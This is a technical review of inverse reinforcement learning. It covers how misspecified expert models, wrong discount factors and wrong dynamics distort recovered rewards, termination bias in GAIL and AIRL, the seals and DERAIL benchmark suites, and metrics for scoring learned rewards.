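The expert's β must be the same in every state, though. Suppose an agent faces two decisions equally often. A mistake in the first reduces the reward by 1, and the expert makes this decision with β = 5. A mistake in the second reduces it by 2, and the expert makes this one less carefully, with β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers reductions of 5 and 2. Under the true reward, getting only the first decision wrong is better than getting only the second wrong, but the recovered reward reverses this ranking. Its optimal policy is still correct because the expert usually takes the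 better action in both cases.

Skalse and Abate's theorems cover the other common errors as well. They assume that the learner knows the expert's complete policy:

| Error in the learner's assumptions | Same optimal policies guaranteed? | Same policy ordering guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β or entropy weight, constant across states | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann learner; the expert's noise has another form, but it tries every action and takes the optimal ones most often | Yes | No |
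| Boltzmann learner, maximum causal entropy expert | No | No |
| Learner assumes optimality, expert makes mistakes | No | No |
| Wrong discount factor | No | No |
| Wrong dynamics | No | No |

The last two rows apply to all three standard models if the agent's actions affect where it goes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. It proves that any error in the discount, however small, or in the dynamics makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

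Suppose an agent can go straight to a goal and earn 1, or take a two-step detour and earn nothing. The expert uses a discount factor of 0.9 and prefers the direct route by 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 could return the correct reward for the direct route but −178 and 200 for the two steps of the detour. With the learner's discount factor, the detour is worth −178 + 0.89 × 200 = 0, which fits the expert's behaviour perfectly. With the correct one, the detour is worth −178 + 0.9 × 200 = 2, which is more than the direct route's 1, so an agent trained on this reward takes the detour.

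A penalty on large rewards would stop an algorithm from returning −178 and 200, but it would not prevent every reversal of this kind. If the direct route were better by only 0.005, detour rewards of −0.89 and 1 would be enough to reverse the preference.

Wrong dynamics can make a learner treat two rewards differently when they differ only by S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same under the true dynamics. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward could assign 1 to all three outcomes, while another assigns −1 to going straight right and 2 to each diagonal, which also averages 1. With the signs reversed for leftward moves, the two rewards give identical behaviour on the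 slippery grid. If the learner wrongly believes that the agent always moves as intended, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

These are worst-case results, in which a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. They don't show how often an actual algorithm goes wrong. A benchmark can measure this by giving the algorithm a slightly wrong discount or simulator and plotting the error in the recovered reward against the error in the discount or simulator.

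### Whether small errors usually stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They study learners that fit reward parameters θ by maximum likelihood, and they measure the mismatch between the expert and the assumed model by the KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. They first show that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is an expert that differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but causes a squared error in θ of more than half the maximum possible. However, this expert departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

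Their main theorem states that the expected squared error in the inferred θ is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the expert and the model, averaged over the states the expert visits. The theorem assumes that the true θ is identifiable and that both the expert and the model are "strongly log-concave" in θ, where c measures the strength of the log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. When behaviour is nearly deterministic, large changes in reward hardly affect it, so c is small and the guarantee is weakest for near-optimal experts.

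Hong and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Small differences between the expert and the model did not cause large reward errors, either with simulated biases or with a bias derived from human demonstrations.

The two groups partly disagree because they define error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between parameters, so inferring a difference of 5 instead of 1 counts as a squared error of 16 even though it doesn't change how policies are ranked. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* rejects such distances because they can be tiny for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assume away the ambiguity that makes the detour example possible. Their bound is therefore most relevant to benchmarks where the reward has a few parameters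 and the demonstrations are rich enough to identify them all.

### Experiments with biased and suboptimal experts

Chan and colleagues created biased experts by changing the Bellman update, the recursive formula for computing optimal values, one part at a time. Lowering the discount factor produces a short-sighted expert, and shifting the transition probabilities towards good outcomes produces an optimistic one. They tested these experts in 20 random MDPs with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. They computed the Bayesian posterior exactly to avoid errors from approximate inference.

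The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. If all 64 candidate rewards are equally likely at the start, ignoring the demonstrations gives a log loss of log 64 ≈ 4.16, so a higher loss means that the learner would have done better without any data. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased expert as merely noisy could produce a loss above this baseline. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength still gave better results than assuming noise.

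They also found that an irrational expert can be more informative than a fully rational one. When the learner had the correct model of the expert, every type of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that led to better inference than rational behaviour did. This is because biased behaviour can depend more on the reward. In their driving example, a rational driver acts the same way whether they prefer high or low speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, which reveals the preference.

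The experts in Kim and colleagues' portal grid made mistakes out of ignorance. Those who knew only one portal each planned as if the others did not exist, so 19 of the 20 would ignore any given portal. This helps explain why the maximum entropy baseline hardly improved as the number of trajectories grew from 100 to 2,000. The baseline pooled the trajectories, and maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is a mistake. Kim and colleagues also proved that maximum entropy and ranking-based methods can have a constant error on datasets where the error bound for their own method is arbitrarily small.

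### How many demonstrations, and from where

More demonstrations reduce sampling error but don't correct a wrong behavioural model. Plotting the error against the number of demonstrations helps separate these two sources of error. A curve that is still falling suggests that the algorithm needs more data, while one that flattens above zero suggests a wrong model or an ambiguity that no amount of data from this expert would resolve.

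The amount of data needed depends on the expert. In the earlier two-action choice, an expert with β = 5 has about a 50% chance of making no mistakes in 100 visits. If it makes none, maximum likelihood drives the estimated difference in value to infinity, or to the designer's limit, even though the learner already picks the right action. An expert with β = 1 makes about 27 mistakes in 100 visits, which is enough to estimate the true difference of 1 with a standard error of about 0.23. The better expert can therefore produce a good policy score but a poor reward score from the same amount of data.

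Near-ties are harder still. If two actions differ by only 0.01, an expert with β = 1 takes the better one 50.25% of the time, and the excess over 50% equals one standard error only after about 40,000 visits. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves more generally that, under any continuous behavioural model, arbitrarily small errors in the estimated policy can lead to large errors in the reward. Restricting the learner to rewards of a fixed size doesn't help, since almost all of that size can come from potential shaping.

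The number of demonstrations can also be misleading if they all start in the same place. In the three-cell world, an optimal expert that starts in C stays there, so a thousand demonstrations contain no more information than one. A single demonstration from A shows the expert's choice in all three cells. Noisy experts visit other states even from a fixed start, but rarely those that take several mistakes in a row to reach.

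Chan and colleagues recorded trajectories of 3, 15 and 30 steps, with ten repetitions from each state that had no reward. The advantage of the most informative biased experts over the rational one was largest at 30 steps, so a benchmark that used only short trajectories would have underestimated it.

Trajectories often differ in length when episodes end at a goal. Snoswell and colleagues point out that earlier maximum entropy algorithms required demonstrations of equal length, and warn that a sampling-based version of the method may give too much weight to short ones. Benchmarks should therefore report the total number of recorded steps as well as the number of trajectories.

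Results are clearest when error is plotted separately against the number of different starting states and the number of trajectories from each. If both numbers increase together, a reader cannot tell whether an algorithm benefits from repetition or from seeing new parts of the environment. The learned reward should also be tested from starting states that the demonstrations did not include, as in the diagnostic task InitShift.

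## Choosing environments for a benchmark suite

The choice of environment determines which errors a benchmark can detect. Many researchers borrow environments from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent is given the reward, so it does not matter if other parts of the task reveal it. In IRL, such leaks cause problems, mostly because of the way episodes end.

### Episodes that give away the objective

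In CartPole, a standard beginner's task, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. Suppose an IRL algorithm learns nothing from the demonstrations and returns a reward of 1 for every state and action. Training on this reward still produces an agent that balances the pole, because dropping it after 20 steps earns 20 and balancing it to the end earns 500. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A constant reward of −1 is enough to train an agent to get there, because reaching the top is the only way to stop the losses.

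A constant reward gives every policy the same return only if all episodes are equally long. The documentation of imitation, a library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, warns that an algorithm can solve some tasks with variable-length episodes by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward".

Some algorithms favour one sign of reward whatever the demonstrations contain. The resulting tendency to prolong episodes or cut them short is called termination bias. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced it to the formulas that turn the discriminator's output D, the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, into a reward. The usual code for these formulas implicitly assigns a reward of zero to everything after the episode ends. The common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode, while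 log D is never positive, so the agent gains by ending it. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the untrained policy, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues showed that an agent can learn from the reward's sign alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, which gives a constant reward of about 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached a return of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved.

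The same bias can make an algorithm fail on a task it should solve. In one of their examples, an agent moves from state 1 to state 2, then either returns to state 1 or moves to a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes straight to the goal, while a second policy loops back once before finishing. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's steps, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the looping policy's, so it gets D = 2/3. The backward step gets D = 0. With natural logarithms, −log(1 − D) gives rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44, so the agent learns to loop. With a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, this form of reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

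Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by treating the end of an episode as a separate state and learning a reward for it. According to the imitation documentation, episode endings still leak information about the reward, because the task's designer chose when episodes end with the reward in mind. The correction only lets every algorithm exploit that information equally well.

### Fixed-length episodes and the seals suite

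Giving every episode the same length removes the bias caused by early termination. In a fixed-length CartPole, each episode runs for 500 steps and a fallen pole stays down. A constant reward of 1 then totals 500 whatever the agent does, so only a reward that distinguishes an upright pole from a fallen one can teach the agent to balance. The code must also apply the learned reward after the fall, because replacing it with zero would make a constant reward of 1 favor balancing again.

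By default, the imitation library stops with an error when a user trains GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length. Its documentation allows a few exceptions, such as tasks with a complex goal and a trivial ending condition. For example, a robot might have to solve a Rubik's cube in an episode that ends early if it falls over. The ending still reveals some information about the reward, and the documentation says users should disclose it prominently.

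*seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes the Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications (seals), which is built on these principles. Part of the suite is "renovated" versions of popular tasks, including simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The renovation removes side channels, such as episode boundaries and scores displayed in the observation, and adds to the observation any information that the true reward depends on. If a task rewards speed but the observation omits it, no function of the observation can equal the true reward, and every algorithm fails for a reason unrelated to its quality.

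The seals package description, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, notes that the Atari games have constant-length episodes but that most still show the score on screen, which can leak information about the reward. Later versions, listed in HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, can mask the score in seven games.

A task can have fixed-length episodes and still not test the reward. The imitation library's *Benchmark Summary* gives scores for five of the renovated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. Behavioural cloning averages 0.93, GAIL 0.94 and AIRL 0.79. AIRL's average is low mainly because it scores 0.63 and 0.46 on two of the robots. Behavioural cloning does well on all five tasks without representing a reward, so a high score on them is not evidence that an algorithm recovered one.

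### DERAIL: one possible failure per task

The other part of seals is a set of small diagnostic tasks that Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) designed around three principles in *DERAIL*. Isolation means that each task tests one capability or tests for one common mistake, so a failure points to its cause. Parsimony means that each task is as simple as possible, so more algorithms can run on it and it is practical to repeat many times. Coverage means that the tasks together test a broad range of abilities. Freire and colleagues compare the tasks to unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time.

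| Task | What the agent has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Choose between a safe route and a risky shortcut | Handling random dynamics |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Keep the episode going, or end it | Termination bias |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a 5-by-5 grid, seeing its position among 20 random numbers | Ignoring irrelevant features |
| Branching | Make ten correct two-way choices in a row | Exploration |
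| Parabola | Follow a randomly drawn curve | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Pick the half of a 50-number list with the larger sum | High-dimensional input |
| InitShift | Act from a starting state the expert never visited | A change of starting state |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a randomly placed goal on a large grid | Generalising to unseen positions |
| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping pairs | Learning a rule that compares items |

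In RiskyPath, the agent starts in s₀. It can walk to the goal through s₁, which always works, or take a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a trap the other half. The goal pays 1 and the trap −100. If each pays once, the safe route returns 1 and the gamble returns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 on average. (The full specification runs for five steps and keeps paying in the final state. This changes the totals but not the right choice. The paper's appendix also lists the shortcut's outcomes as s₁ and the goal, which contradicts the main text and looks like a misprint.)

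Maximum entropy IRL can infer the wrong reward from this choice because it handles random dynamics poorly, as described in the first section. It weights each trajectory by its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its return. With the true reward, the safe route has a weight of e¹ = 2.72, the successful shortcut 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36, and the trap almost nothing. Leaving aside trajectories that linger in s₁, the model therefore predicts that an expert with this reward takes the shortcut a third of the time and practically never lands in the trap. The expert in fact never takes the shortcut, so the true reward seems to fit the demonstrations badly, and the algorithm has to distort it to explain them. Maximum causal entropy IRL compares the expected returns of the two actions, 1 for the safe route and −49.5 for the shortcut, and correctly predicts that the expert will almost never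 gamble. The results were consistent with this analysis, as maximum entropy IRL performed poorly and the causal version performed well.

Demonstrations alone are not enough to solve the InitShift task. The environment is a tree with two levels of left-right choices and four leaves, with rewards of 1, −1, −1 and 2 from left to right. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice to reach the leaf with reward 2. The learner starts one step down on the left, where it can reach only the leaves with rewards 1 and −1. Swapping these two rewards would not change the expert's behavior, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about which leaf is better.

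Algorithms that learned a reward for states and actions did worse than random on InitShift. The expert always went right, so these algorithms tended to reward going right, which leads to a reward of −1 from the learner's starting state. Algorithms with state-only rewards came closer to the random score. The only method that succeeded learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations, and it could compare trajectories from the learner's starting state.

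A designer should therefore exclude InitShift from any average used to rank demonstration-based algorithms. It is still useful for testing methods that can ask for more information. It can also help detect flaws, because an algorithm that reliably passes without such information must have access to leaked information or a built-in preference that happens to give the right answer. An algorithm that prefers going left would pass the published version every time, but randomly swapping the two left leaves between runs would expose this preference. According to seals' *Diagnostic Tasks*, the released suite has separate training and test environments for InitShift.

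### What DERAIL found

Freire and colleagues ran six kinds of algorithm, several in more than one implementation. Each had 15 runs of 500,000 steps, and the algorithms that learn from demonstrations received the same number of steps of expert behaviour, so a shortage of demonstrations cannot explain the failures.

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− produced the clearest result. Both have the same three states and a ten-step limit. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave for the third, which ends the episode. Every step in EarlyTerm+ gives a reward of 1, so staying gives a total of 10 and leaving at the first chance gives 2. Every step in EarlyTerm− gives a reward of −1, so leaving is best. The GAIL implementations from imitation and from Stable Baselines, another library, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third implementation,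 by Justin Fu, did the reverse.

All three implementations are nominally the same algorithm. Fu's would have ranked last on a benchmark where long episodes were always good and first on one where short episodes were always good, and neither ranking would have measured how well the code learns from demonstrations.

Other differences between implementations had less obvious causes. Imitation's AIRL came close to the expert on Parabola, while Fu's did worse than random. The GAIL from Stable Baselines scored well below the other two on NoisyObs, Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal. Tuning would not change the sign of a reward formula, but it might narrow some of these gaps, since Freire and colleagues mostly used default settings.

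Behavioural cloning usually scored near the expert or near random. It was close to random on Parabola and Sort. Freire and colleagues conjecture that it generalises worse to new states than reward learning does because it has no built-in tendency towards goal-directed behaviour. But it matched the expert on ProcGoal, which also requires generalisation. They suggest ProcGoal's discrete states and actions may make the task easier for behavioural cloning.

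In the LargestSum task, the true reward depends on the action. Algorithms that assume the reward depends only on the state cannot represent it, and they performed poorly on this task.

DERAIL scores only the return of the learned policy. Adding a reward score would be easy for the smallest tasks, whose rewards are lists of a few numbers.

### What other suites hold fixed and what they vary

Several other suites change a different part of the problem. *irl-benchmark* (Garriga-Alonso, Osika and colleagues) provides code for comparing IRL algorithms on FrozenLake, a slippery gridworld. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a simulated robot can carry out a demonstrated task after its surroundings change. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reveals the reward and hides a constraint,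 such as a speed limit. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reruns a 2019 gridworld benchmark by Shah and colleagues, in which the experts have different biases. Objectworld (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) scatters coloured objects over a gridworld and bases the reward on the distance to objects of certain colours.

| Suite | Held fixed | Varied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| irl-benchmark | Type of task | Grid size | None listed |
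| MAGICAL | Goal, episode length, arrangement in the demonstrations | Positions, colours, shapes, number of blocks, friction and motor strength | Task success from 0 to 1 |
| Constraint inference | Reward, which the algorithm knows | Noise in the dynamics, rule-breaking demonstrations, number of constraints | Reward collected before a violation, and violation rate |
| Shah gridworld | Grid size, number of rewarded cells | Layout, bias of the expert | Percentage of the best possible true return |
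| Objectworld | Rule that produces the reward | Placement of objects, number of irrelevant colours | Return lost under the true reward |

The irl-benchmark project aimed to create a reproducible standard. Its documentation, *irl benchmark*, states that IRL papers often omit the expert demonstrations they used and that no one is really sure what the state of the art is. The code includes four algorithms, two of them variants of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, but only two environments, both versions of FrozenLake. The README's metrics section is empty. Without an agreed metric, two groups can run the same code and still report results that can't be compared.

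MAGICAL separates the demonstration setting from the test setting more carefully than the other suites do. In each of its eight tasks, people control a robot that pushes blocks or drives to a region, always from the same starting arrangement. Each test variant randomises one aspect of the world, except the last, which randomises all of them. With ten demonstrations per task, behavioural cloning's average score fell from 0.64 in the original arrangement to 0.14 when the positions were random, and GAIL's fell from 0.72 to 0.22. In one task, the agent made much the same forward arc wherever it started.

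Because the variants are separate, MAGICAL also shows that both methods did better with new shapes than with new colours. GAIL scored 0.60 on shapes and 0.27 on colours, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. MAGICAL is limited as a test of IRL because its scoring function grades the whole trajectory and need not be a sum of rewards for individual steps. MAGICAL can grade the behaviour that a recovered reward produces, but there may be no true reward function to compare with the recovered one.

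Liu and colleagues make the reward public because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour. They added constraints to five MuJoCo tasks, for instance by forbidding a robot to enter part of its track. They also built a driving environment of 3,041 scenarios from recordings of traffic on German highways. A trained agent produces the demonstrations under a limit the researchers chose, either a maximum speed of 40 metres per second or a minimum distance of 20 metres. The other cars follow the recordings, and the recorded drivers' own limits are unknown.

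Before comparing algorithms, Liu and colleagues checked that each constraint mattered. An agent trained on the reward alone tended to break the constraint and get more reward, whereas an agent given the constraint obeyed it and got less. Without this check, a low violation rate might only mean that breaking the constraint brought no extra reward. They also needed to measure both violation rate and reward. With the distance limit, an adversarial method modelled on GAIL broke the constraint in only 19% of test runs but had an average reward of −17.0. The method that Liu and colleagues proposed broke it in 31% of runs and had an average reward of 4.6.

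The Shah gridworld isolates the effect of the expert's mistakes on the recovered reward. Its grid has a 14-by-14 interior, seven cells with a reward or penalty, random slips and a small penalty for each move. The experts include optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners, and planners whose preferences change over time, whether or not they foresee the change. Each also has a noisy version. The benchmark scores a recovered reward by planning optimally with it, so an imperfect reinforcement learning run cannot lower the score. Objectworld instead tests whether an algorithm can represent the form of the true reward. An object of one colour can be good or bad depending on which other colour is nearby, so an algorithm that adds up a separate contribution from the distance to each colour cannot represent the reward exactly.

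### Recent papers still choose their own tests

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no standard suite for IRL, and recent papers still assemble their own. *TW-CRL* (2025) uses eight environments, including mazes with hidden traps, robot arm tasks and a continuous version of MountainCar. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds random penalties to existing robot tasks, trains risk-averse experts on them and gives the algorithms ten demonstrations. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports the success rate in mazes and the number of completed subtasks in a simulated kitchen. For two harder manipulation tasks, it checks only whether the recovered reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones.

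Each choice may suit the paper's proposed method, but together the choices make results almost impossible to compare across papers. A reward that separates good trajectories from bad ones may still fail when an agent trains on it, because training takes the agent to states that neither set of trajectories contains. *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses part of the comparison problem with a shared library of algorithms and published benchmark results. Shared code removes some of the differences that DERAIL found between implementations, but researchers still have to choose which environments to run it in.

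*Can we hop in general?* (2024) argues from experiments with Hopper that the choice of benchmark also affects how researchers judge algorithms in reinforcement learning, and that they have largely neglected this choice as a research question. An environment's name is also a poor guide to what makes it difficult. The paper concludes that the intuitive idea of a hopping robot does not capture the relevant aspects of the task.

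### Realistic tasks and diagnostic tasks

The main argument for realistic tasks is that success on small ones may not carry over. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier constraint inference papers for relying on deterministic worlds with few states and actions, because it is hard to generalise from these to practical applications. Camera input, continuous movement and other people create difficulties that no four-state task contains. DERAIL's coverage principle is meant to give confidence that an algorithm that passes every small test will also do well on general tasks, but Freire and colleagues report no experiment that checks this. They present their suite as a complement to realistic benchmarks.

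The argument for diagnostic tasks is that a poor score on a realistic task has too many possible causes. For example, when Freire and colleagues added an exploration bonus to the method that learns from comparisons, its score rose on Branching, where the only difficulty is exploration, and fell on ProcGoal, probably because the agent explored too much. A complex task would have combined both effects in a single score.

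Many "realistic" tasks also pair a realistic control problem with an unrealistically simple reward. Toyer and colleagues point out that the goal in most of the standard MuJoCo tasks is simply to run forward. Controlling a many-jointed robot is hard, but recovering a reward that can be described in a few words shows little about whether an algorithm can infer complicated goals. A designer who wants realism should therefore make the reward harder to guess before making the robot harder to control.

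A sensible suite includes both diagnostic and realistic tasks and reports their results separately. The diagnostic tasks show what an algorithm gets wrong, and the realistic ones show whether it still works with many states and approximate planning. Averaging the results would let a good score on a robot task offset a basic error on RiskyPath.

### A checklist for designers

- Include small tasks that the designer can solve exactly. The best policy for a recovered reward is then a matter of calculation, and a low score cannot result from poor training. On DERAIL's Sort, even agents trained on the true reward did not match the expert in every run, so a low score there may have nothing to do with the reward.
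- Give every episode the same length, including those in the test variants. MAGICAL uses a single length for all variants of a task so that an early ending cannot reveal the goal.
- Look for leaks of the reward in everything the algorithm receives, such as a score on the screen or a signal that marks success. Also check the opposite error, an observation that omits something the reward depends on.
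- Run trivial rewards as controls. Train agents on constant rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and on the output of an untrained discriminator, and report their scores beside those of the algorithms. If a control reaches a third of the expert's return, as on Hopper, then a result slightly above a third means very little.
- Hold back at least one change of dynamics, and make sure that the demonstrations contain enough information to handle it. In the three-cell world from the first section, the designer could reverse the controls, so that "left" moves the agent right and "right" moves it left. The agent can still reach the same neighbouring cells, so any state-based reward that makes the expert's route strictly best in the original world still leads to C.
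- Include a task on which copying the expert fails. The reversed controls achieve this too. A cloned policy keeps choosing "right" and returns 0 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C, while an agent that plans with the true reward returns 8.1, 9 and 10.

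## Scoring the policy that a recovered reward produces

Most IRL papers judge a recovered reward by the behaviour it leads to, usually with the rollout method, which Gleave and colleagues trace to the earliest work on IRL. The result is easy to interpret, but it depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward, and papers often score different policies under the same name.

### The rollout method

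1. Freeze the recovered reward so that later training cannot change it.
2. Put it into the environment in place of the true reward.
3. Train a new policy from a random starting point. In a small MDP, compute the optimal policy instead.
4. Restore the true reward, let the policy act, and average its return over many episodes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several random seeds.
6. Train more policies on the true reward itself, with the same training algorithm and the same number of steps.

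Papers sometimes skip the last step, but it shows what the training algorithm can achieve when the reward contains no errors.

The method is slow because every reward needs several training runs. Gleave and colleagues took about 16 minutes to train one policy on PointMass, a toy task in which an agent moves along a line. At that rate, scoring five rewards with three seeds each takes about four hours.

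### Four formulas

Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the true reward, and J the average of V over the starting states. The subscript E marks the expert, and L marks the policy trained on the recovered reward. J* is the best possible return, and J₀ is the return of a random policy.

- **Inverse learning error** is ‖V_E − V_L‖, the size of the difference between the two value functions. One common choice is the square root of the sum of (V_E(s) − V_L(s))² over all states.
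- **Expected value difference** is J* − J_L, the regret averaged over the starting states. Some papers use J_E in place of J*.
- **Share of matching actions** is the fraction of states in which the two policies choose the same action.
- **Normalised return** is (J_L − J₀) / (J_E − J₀), which is 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert.

These scores can disagree even in the three-cell world from the first section, where the expert always goes right and collects 1 for every step in C. Suppose three recovered rewards each lead to a policy that wrongly goes left in one cell and goes right in the other two. Episodes start in each cell equally often.

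| Cell where the policy goes left | Value from A, B, C | Matching actions | Inverse learning error | Expected value difference | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1, 9, 10 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0, 9, 10 | 2 of 3 | 8.1 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| B | 0, 0, 10 | 2 of 3 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 0 |
| C | 4.3, 4.7, 5.3 | 2 of 3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 0.25 |

The share of matching actions is the same for all three mistakes, although the one in B makes the policy no better than random. The mistake in C has the lowest inverse learning error, but the mistake in A has the lowest expected value difference, because squaring gives extra weight to a large loss concentrated in one state. The starting states also matter. If every episode started in C, only the mistake in C would reduce the return.

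Normalising returns makes them comparable across tasks. In the imitation experiments of Fu and colleagues, AIRL scored −204.7 on Pendulum, a pole-swinging task, and 1,238.6 on the simulated ant. Random policies scored −654.5 and −108.1 on the two tasks, and experts scored −179.6 and 1,537.9, so AIRL's normalised returns are 0.95 and 0.82.

The normalised return can also exceed 1, because a trained expert is rarely optimal. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 and the expert 1,811. Inverse learning error measures only the size of the difference in value, so it would count this improvement as an error. A score that keeps the sign of the difference is safer when the expert is noisy or only partly trained.

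### Good rewards that fail and bad rewards that pass

The rollout method can give a good reward a low score when training fails. Suppose the true reward is nonzero only after ten correct two-way choices in a row, and an algorithm recovers it exactly. An agent that explores at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, so after 500 attempts there is a 61% chance that it has never seen the reward, in which case the recovered reward gets the same score as a useless one.

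Another algorithm might return the same reward plus potential shaping that adds a small reward after each correct choice. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, but an agent learns much faster from the shaped one. A policy score therefore partly measures how easy the reward is to optimise.

The scale of the reward has a similar effect. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that settings such as the learning rate can depend on the scale, so they normalise each learned reward before training on it. Without this step, two rewards that differ only by a factor of 100 can produce different scores.

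The opposite error occurs when a bad reward passes because the test never reaches its faults. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go to one of three states, A, B or C. Suppose their true values are 10, 5 and 0, and the recovered values are 10, 0 and 5. The recovered reward has B and C the wrong way round, but the agent goes to A and the regret is zero. The error appears only if the agent can no longer reach A:

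| States the agent can reach | Choice under the recovered reward | True value of the choice | Best available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A, B | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C | C | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With A blocked, the agent takes the worse of the two remaining options. A random choice between B and C would earn 2.5 on average, so the normalised return falls from 1 to −1. Blocking B or C would also change the environment, but it would not have revealed the error.

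An imperfect agent reveals a little more. If it takes its second choice a tenth of the time, it earns 9 on average when trained on the recovered reward and 9.5 when trained on the true one, but this half-point difference is easy to mistake for noise between training runs. Gleave and colleagues argue more generally that any method that treats the reward as a black box can only provide information about the transitions it visits during testing.

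### Three policies reported under one name

When a paper reports the return of an IRL algorithm, the number may belong to any of three policies:

- The generator policy, which adversarial algorithms such as AIRL train alongside the reward.
- A policy retrained from scratch on the frozen reward, in the same environment.
- A policy retrained from scratch on the frozen reward after the environment has changed.

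Gleave and colleagues measured all three in PointMaze, a task from the AIRL paper in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained two AIRL rewards, one that depended only on the state and one that could also use the action. For comparison, they learned one reward by regression on the true reward values and another from preferences between pairs of trajectories. They trained nine policies on each reward in the original maze and nine in a version with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

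| Reward | Generator policy | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The generators from two versions of AIRL solved the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, compared with −5.19 for training on the true reward. But new policies trained in the same maze on the two recovered rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, about as poorly as those trained on Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to mislead. AIRL did badly even though they had given it an advantage by running each version five times and keeping the reward from the run with the highest true return.

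Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes but fail on those a new policy makes. One way this could happen is that the generator enters a corner early in training, the discriminator learns to give the corner a low reward, and the generator leaves. The discriminator then sees almost no data from the corner, so later updates can accidentally raise its reward again. This doesn't affect the generator, which is already heading for the goal. But a new policy starts by exploring, so it reaches the corner and stays there.

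This problem mostly affects algorithms that train the policy gradually. In a small MDP, maximum causal entropy IRL can solve for the policy again after every change to the reward. The final policy then depends only on the final reward, and recomputing it in the same environment gives the same result. Snoswell and colleagues show, however, that the original maximum entropy model can be read as a policy that changes from one time step to the next, so its behaviour can differ from that of a fixed policy optimised for the recovered reward. A benchmark should specify which of the two it scores.

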